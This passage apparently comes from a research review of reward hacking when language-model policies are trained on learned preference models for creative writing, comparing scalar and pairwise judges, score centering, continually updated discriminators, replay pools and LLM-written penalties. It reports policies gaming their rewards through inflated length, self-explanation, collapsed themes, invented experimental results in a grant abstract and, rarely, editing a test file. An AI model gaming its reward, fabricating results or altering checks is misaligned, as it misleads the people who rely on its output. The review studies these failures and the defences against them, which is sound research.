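Stories, poems and messages are especially exposed to reward hacking because no program can check them. The policies that wrote the break-up messages had started from supervised training. In Jia and colleagues' main experiment, both policies started instead from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. One trained with GRPO on a scalar score from a preference model trained on 200,000 pairs, including 30,000 writing pairs. The other trained with a pairwise generative judge, a language model that reads two texts, writes a critique and gives each a mark from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the second policy's training picked one of its samples at random as a reference and gave each of the others a reward of +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it didn't.

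The table compares the results with those of an existing supervised model. The in-house test uses a preference model that agreed well with human judgements. WritingBench is a public benchmark.

| Policy | Mean length | Self-explanation | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the scalar score | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained with the pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 | 8.29 |
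| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 3.31 | 8.56 |

Self-explanation made up 22% of the average text from the scalar-trained policy and accounted for most of the difference in length. Some of the policy's responses turned into gibberish during training, yet it scored highest on WritingBench, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the worst policy.

The scalar model was nevertheless more accurate on fixed pairs. On creative writing, it agreed with human preferences 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. The experiment doesn't show that scalar scores themselves caused the trouble, because the two policies were also trained with different algorithms. When people compared policies that both started from the supervised model, they rated 120 cases as equal, preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge in 28, and preferred the scalar-trained one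 in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The benchmark excludes texts with errors and pairs with large differences in length, so a judge has to recognise originality, style and emotional effect. Four scalar preference models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while a judge that reasons before deciding reached 81.8%.

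That contrast overstates the case for reasoning. The 81.8% is one model's score in English. The three reasoning judges ranged from 50.3% to 81.8% across the two languages and averaged 64.6%. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9% without special training, and those with extended reasoning did no better than the rest. One of the four scalar models was built for mathematics, and two of the four have identical English results in every genre but one, which looks like a copying error. Jia and colleagues' scalar model, which was trained on writing pairs, scored well above 52.7% on their own test, so the training data may matter as much as the type of model.

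Reasoning may be a disadvantage for a judge once a policy trains on its verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. Both kinds are generative, so the study doesn't test scalar scores. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, supplied the labels for the smaller judges and then rated the policies trained on those judges' verdicts.

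On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with reasoning judges fell an average of 130 points from their peaks by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating under that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Even among versions of the same model, the most accurate judge didn't produce the best policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

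This result also has weaknesses. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, and the gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family as the judges it favoured. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the best outputs, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to favour either side. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line.

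Both the writing experiments and those of Eisenstein and colleagues indicate that accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicts how a preference model will behave as a reward, because training moves the policy to texts that the fixed pairs don't contain.

### Does score centering prevent reward hacking?

If a preference model scores the looping answer about companies above an ordinary one, changing the offset shifts both scores equally, so best-of-n, the KL-penalised optimum and GRPO still favour the looping answer. Except in setups that use fixed penalties or multiply rewards together, centering can reduce hacking only by changing the network's parameters, the effect of a sigmoid or the way an ensemble combines its scores.

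Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues show that centering isn't enough to stop a policy from gaming the reward. The team trained all its preference models for Reddit summaries and dialogue with the centering penalty, at a coefficient of 0.01. The policies still doubled the length of their summaries and filled their answers with lists, and with the smallest models, quality collapsed when the KL penalty was weak. The team trained no models without centering for comparison, so the centering penalty might have made these problems somewhat milder or somewhat worse.

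Through the shared parameters, centering could make the reward either easier or harder to game. Suppose every human reference in the training pairs lacks headings and every policy sample has them. If the score is a constant b, plus w for a text without headings, the two scores in each pair are w + b and b. Setting b to −w/2 makes every sum zero, so the centering penalty places no limit on w. Weight on a feature such as the number of correct facts does incur a penalty, because the feature's level varies between prompts and a constant cannot cancel it. With origin-labelled pairs, centering can therefore shift weight towards the cues that separate the two sources most cleanly, which are also easy to game. It would discourage reliance on length only if some prompts call for much longer texts than others.

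The most encouraging evidence on this route comes from Hong and colleagues, whose batch-wide variant shortened answers while raising their win rate. When Zhang and colleagues varied the ordinary penalty, they measured only benchmark accuracy, which is weak evidence about hacking.

The reason to control the offset is clearer with a sigmoid reward. If the looping answer scores 7.1 and an ordinary answer scores 2, their sigmoids are 0.999 and 0.881, so a generator that samples in proportion to them would pick the looping answer only 1.13 times as often. If the model's scores for that prompt were all 8 points lower, the sigmoids would be 0.289 and 0.0025, and the ratio would be 117. Centering can keep scores from falling that low. But with origin-labelled pairs, it puts zero midway between the human reference and the policy sample, so typical samples start below zero, where the sigmoid is still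 close to an exponential. The sigmoid's upper limit has little effect until a text scores as more human than that midpoint.

Xue and colleagues, whose span-copying generator uses such a reward, didn't test it without centering. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also argues for a sigmoid of centered scores, but it centers them by subtracting the scores of reference texts when computing the reward. Evidence for that method doesn't apply to a penalty used while the preference model trains.

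Centering aligns the offsets of the reward models in an ensemble, which makes their minimum, median and mean minus standard deviation meaningful. But these cautious rules brought little extra benefit over the plain mean. For Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter models, the mean of five differently pretrained models won 90.0% of best-of-64 comparisons, ahead of the mean minus the standard deviation (89.5%), the median (88.9%) and the minimum (88.3%). Offsets don't change how the mean ranks texts, so the best result there didn't depend on centering to align them. With the smallest models, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation beat the mean, but by at most one percentage point.

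Normalising advantages within a group doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking either. *ERPO* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning models, states that it does, because the advantages must sum to zero. Its proof shows that a policy can't raise all its advantages at once, but not that the right samples get the positive ones. If the looping answer scores 7.1 and three ordinary answers score 2, 1.5 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.71, −0.37, −0.57 and −0.78. These sum to zero, but the policy still learns to write more like the looping answer and less like the others.

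A direct test would be to train the same policy against two preference models that differ only in the centering penalty and then have people judge the texts, but none of these experiments does this.

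## Which defences reduce this gaming?

Once a policy finds texts that a frozen preference model overrates, the reward keeps favouring them for the rest of training. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift towards these texts, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent systems omit it. Ensembles of preference models also help, but their members share many errors. A more direct defence is to keep retraining the preference model on the policy's newest samples. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a wider move towards training the policy and preference model together.

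Retraining with origin labels takes little work, because every new policy sample counts as a rejected text without anyone reading it. With judged pairs, people or another model would first have to compare the new samples.

### Frozen and updated preference models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) trains small policies to write like GPT-5-Chat, using its answers without access to its token probabilities. These answers replace human references. The method is called generative adversarial distillation. It starts with a warm-up of one pass over the data, in which the policy imitates the teacher's answers and the preference model learns to score them above the policy's own. Training then alternates between the two models. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt and is updated by GRPO with their scores as rewards. The preference model then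 takes a Bradley-Terry step on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's.

For comparison, the team trained a preference model for two passes on samples from the warmed-up policy and then froze it. After about 300 steps against this frozen model, the policy produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers on the main test set averaged 329 tokens. With the updated model, training stayed stable for the whole run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

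Updating didn't entirely remove the pressure towards longer answers. The 3-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from 339 to 438 tokens, and all five policies ended up wordier than both the teacher and their own starting points. The team chose which saved version of each policy to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so these figures may make the method look better than it is.

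The next table gives quality scores for the 3-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o marked each answer and a reference answer it had written itself. The score is the policy's percentage of the combined marks, so 50 means equal marks.

| Version | Main test | Mean of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| Imitation only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| Updated model, cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
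| Updated model, Bradley-Terry loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |

The pointwise cross-entropy loss barely improved on imitation, while the Bradley-Terry loss added 1.4 to 1.7 points. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's argument that a pairwise loss keeps the model learning from real examples. However, Ye and colleagues ran this comparison at one model size and give no error ranges. In almost all comparisons with the original or imitation-only policies, human annotators preferred the full method's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

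This defence requires a second network as large as the policy, with its own training step on every batch. The largest run, with a 14-billion-parameter policy, took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. Retraining can also shift the overall level of the scores, which is harmless here because GRPO cancels the shift. If a generator uses the sigmoid of the score, however, each update could change the reward ratios unless centering or another method keeps the offset fixed.

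Wiliński and colleagues first trained against a frozen discriminator, and average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. They then repeated the run and refitted the discriminator throughout training, and average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens. A judge model preferred the second policy to the first in 84.2% of comparisons that produced a winner. The table shows win rates against the original model, in per cent, with and without length among the discriminator's features.

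| Features | Starting policy | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| With length | Supervised model | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Without length | Supervised model | 83.7 | 84.6 |

When length was removed from the discriminator's features, freezing the discriminator did almost no damage. A developer who knows which cue the policy will exploit can therefore delete it, and updating the discriminator helps most against exploits that nobody anticipated. Deleting a cue is easy here only because this discriminator uses eight named features. A neural preference model that takes the whole text as input has no list of named features to delete from.

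Refitting such a small classifier takes almost no compute, but two of its features are helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from a 27-billion-parameter language model, which has to rate every sample. The discriminator also can't correct faults that its features don't capture, and learning from demonstrations wasn't always the best use of the ratings. With a policy from Google's Gemma family, using the average of the two ratings as the reward gave a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for the updated discriminator.

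### Why updating works, and how it goes wrong

Updating the preference model also counters the overshoot that a frozen model causes even when its scores are perfect. In the earlier two-text example, humans write A 80% of the time and the starting policy does so 50% of the time. The frozen score favours A by 1.39 however often the policy writes it. If the policy reaches 94%, a preference model retrained on its new samples would ideally score A at log(0.8/0.94), or −0.16, and B at log(0.2/0.06), or 1.20. The reward would then favour B by about 1.37 and push the policy back towards B.

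We can work out where this process settles. Let p be the human distribution, q₀ the starting policy and q the current one. Training stops changing the policy when q is already the best response to a score learned from its own samples:

q ∝ q₀ · (p/q)^(1/β).

Collecting the powers of q on one side gives

q ∝ p^(1/(1+β)) · q₀^(β/(1+β)).

For any positive KL weight β, the resulting policy lies between the starting policy and the human distribution. With β = 0.1, it writes A 78% of the time, compared with 99.9999% under the frozen score.

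Reaching that point requires small steps. With β = 0.5, a policy that went all the way to its optimum before each retraining would write A 94% of the time, then 6%, then 99.98%, and the swings would keep growing. Real systems therefore alternate between updating the policy and retraining the reward model after every batch or so. Even so, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind, trained on simulated human choices, collapse after some number of batches. A lower learning rate delays the collapse but reduces performance. The paper avoids the collapse with a small change to the policy's update rule.

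Retraining only on the newest samples can also bring old exploits back. Ma and colleagues describe a policy that switches from inventing facts to refusing unhelpfully, so the preference model then gets few examples of invented facts. The problem can arise even with the ideal score.

| Kind of answer | Teacher | Earlier policy | Current policy | Ideal score, newest samples only | Ideal score, half old samples |
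|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Invented facts | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.61 | −1.81 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −2.62 | −2.07 |

The current policy invents facts less often than the teacher does, so invented facts score higher than correct answers and the policy drifts back to inventing them. Mixing in the earlier samples makes invented facts score low again.

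The opposite danger is that the preference model separates the two sources too easily, which can collapse the spread of the samples' scores. Ye and colleagues got worse results when they unbalanced the two networks. Giving a 3-billion-parameter policy a 7-billion-parameter preference model lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, skipping the policy's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the preference model then telling the texts apart easily. Skipping the preference model's warm-up instead lowered the score to 49.0, no better than imitation alone.

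### Keeping old samples

Ma and colleagues' remedy, persistent negatives, stores recent comparisons in a pool and draws half of each preference-model batch from it. Each stored comparison contains the prompt, the teacher's answer and the policy's answer. The policy still trains only on fresh samples. Because old comparisons replace new ones in the batch, the preference model needs no extra computation, and the pool of 4,096 comparisons takes up little memory.

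The team tested this on two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three judge models and four sets of prompts. Persistent negatives beat ordinary generative adversarial distillation in all 24 combinations. The average margin was 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the policy and judge. In one of the better cases, the original policy scored 42.4, compared with 45.1 after ordinary distillation and 47.0 with persistent negatives. The 24 results are far from independent because they share prompts and answers, but the team also repeated the training with three random seeds per policy.

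The preference model was also steadier. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% six times with ordinary training and once with the pool. When accuracy is below 50%, the policy's answers tend to outscore the teacher's, so the reward briefly ranks the two in the wrong order.

Old samples bias the score because they make it reflect a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool lowers the reward's average squared error if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias. For example, if the variance falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and the squared bias is 0.1, the average squared error falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The proof assumes, rather than shows, that a real training run meets this condition.

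The pool also covers only about 16 steps, so an exploit that the policy abandoned a hundred steps earlier would have dropped out. The gains may therefore come more from smoothing the reward between steps than from keeping a long record of past failures. The evaluation measured overall answer quality, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Counting how often particular exploits return would be a better test.

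### Controlling the speed of retraining

Reinforced Adversarial Learning, the method of Bou and colleagues, keeps the alternating scheme but regulates how quickly the judge improves. The judge is pointwise, and the reward is the probability it assigns to an answer being a reference. After a warm-up, training skips the judge's update whenever the judge's running accuracy exceeds a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). A limit on consecutive skips ensures that the judge still trains on the policy's current output from time to time.

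For their hardest task, the team added two more controls. They drew a third of the judge's training examples from a replay store that reached back 500 batches, much further than Ma and colleagues' pool. They also computed rewards with a separate copy of the judge, whose weights moved only 0.5% of the way towards the newly trained ones at each update. The copy takes about 138 updates to absorb half of any change, so a sudden shift in the judge can't immediately redirect the policy.

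A program can check the answers in three of the tasks: multiplication, converting a written chemical structure to a molecular formula, and Countdown-Code, in which the policy writes an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The results of these checks were used only for evaluation, except in the first row of the table. Scores are out of 100, and in Countdown-Code a readable program that fails its test still earns 20.

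| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Judge the same size as the policy | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Imitation of the references | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |

With the larger judges (4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks), the learned reward matched or beat the exact check, though Bou and colleagues trained these runs for longer than the ones that used the check. With smaller judges, results on Countdown-Code levelled off or got worse. On molecular formulas, plain imitation beat every kind of reinforcement learning.

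These results seem to contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who found that a larger preference model made things worse and a pointwise loss hardly helped. Bou and colleagues' gate may make a strong judge usable, and their reward can't exceed 1. The tasks also differ. In Bou and colleagues' tasks, only a correct answer resembles a correct reference, so a stronger judge has a real difference to detect. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

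In Countdown-Code, the policy could also cheat by editing the test file that checks its program. It rarely did, but this exploit was easy to catch because the judge's input shows whether the file has changed, and no reference answer changes it.

The hardest task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the title. A 32-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 235-billion-parameter judge. After training, a panel of five language models picked the policy's abstract as the real one in 35% of comparisons, up from at most 4%. Human experts did so 55% of the time, up from 44%. The 55% figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so the experts may have been guessing.

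The policy was trained to fool the judges, and success at this is weak evidence that an abstract describes good science. One generated abstract, about kidney injury, fooled all five models and most of the experts. It reports preliminary mouse experiments in which a new nanomedicine outperformed the leading drug candidate. The policy had never received any experimental results, so it made them up. Real abstracts often cite preliminary data, so rewarding the policy for resembling them teaches it to cite some too. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real results.

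In another experiment, the policy wrote research abstracts without being given a field, while all the references came from biomedicine. With an updated judge, nearly all its abstracts became biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early dip. With a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 125 of 128 final abstracts were about Pacific oysters exposed to microplastics, although the judge was told in its prompt that the real papers were biomedical. This comparison does not isolate the effect of updating, because the frozen judge also compared pairs of abstracts by following a prompt and had never trained on the references.

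The main drawback of Reinforced Adversarial Learning is that the judge may need to be several times as large as the policy, although developers can discard it after training. Stability is also a problem. On the grant abstracts, the share of judges fooled fell and recovered repeatedly during training, even with replay and averaged weights. Every run used both controls, so their contribution is unknown.

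### Penalties written during training

When a preference model has learned from human judgements of quality, a developer may prefer to keep it fixed and correct its errors with penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) does this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent policy samples with their scores and looks for bad habits in the samples that scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those samples. If it finds the same habit in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description that a judge can check on a single text. A further check discards descriptions that overlap with existing ones, and each round adds at most one penalty.

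A smaller language model then checks every policy sample against the list, and the reward becomes

reward = s(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties the text triggers).

A penalty leaves the list once no checked sample triggers it, and it can return later. The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait.

Suppose one story scores 12.4 and triggers two penalties of 0.5 each, while another scores 11.8 and triggers none. The second story wins, because the first story's reward falls to 11.4. With only one penalty, the first story would get 11.9 and win. An exploit that triggers one penalty therefore still increases the reward if it raises the score by more than 0.5. A constant offset in the scores cancels, as in ordinary GRPO, but doubling the scores would halve the relative weight of the penalties, since this version doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

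The creative-writing experiment used a Bradley-Terry preference model trained on people's choices between stories. When the model's score was the only reward, the policy's stories converged on one theme regardless of the prompt, and by the end almost all of them contained the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the preference model never scores. The share of reasoning texts naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

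With Dynalize, the language model found 15 kinds of fault over 200 steps. Some were plain failures, such as garbled words in the middle of a sentence. Others were habits of plot:

- At step 40 it objected to stakes that swell to a cosmic scale, as in a story about a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent.
- At step 95 it objected to villains who abandon their beliefs after one short speech.
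- At step 135 it objected to endings in which a stranger reveals that the hero's guilty secret had actually saved many lives.

The table compares training with and without penalties on two tasks, writing stories and writing counselling replies. An outside benchmark scores stories from 0 to 100 and counselling replies from 1 to 6.

| Task and reward | Preference score near the end | Best benchmark result | Final benchmark result |
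|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, score only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Counselling, score only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark result fell. With penalties, the policy ended with a lower preference score but a better benchmark result than the ordinary run had reached at its peak, so stopping the ordinary run at the right moment would not have matched it. The penalized run's stories still lost 1.6 points between their best result and the end, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not fully stop it.

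The model that wrote the penalties, GLM 5.2, also judged the benchmarks, so part of the gain could reflect its own preferences. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings showed gains at least as large. They report no such check for the stories.

Dynalize requires a judge to read every sample, and it can act only after an exploit has become common enough to notice. Its penalties may also be too blunt for fiction. A twist that redeems the hero can work well in one story and become tiresome when every story uses it, but the penalty is the same for the first use and the thousandth. A policy could learn to avoid the twist entirely, which would reduce variety in a different way.

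Baldo and colleagues also used the list of faults to test whether better data would fix the preference model. For the counselling task, they built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the known faults and the rejected reply had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model. Its accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a policy was trained on the new score, its benchmark results again rose and then fell, and most of the faults it developed were new. The team retrained the preference model only once and then froze it, so the policy again had a fixed target to exploit.
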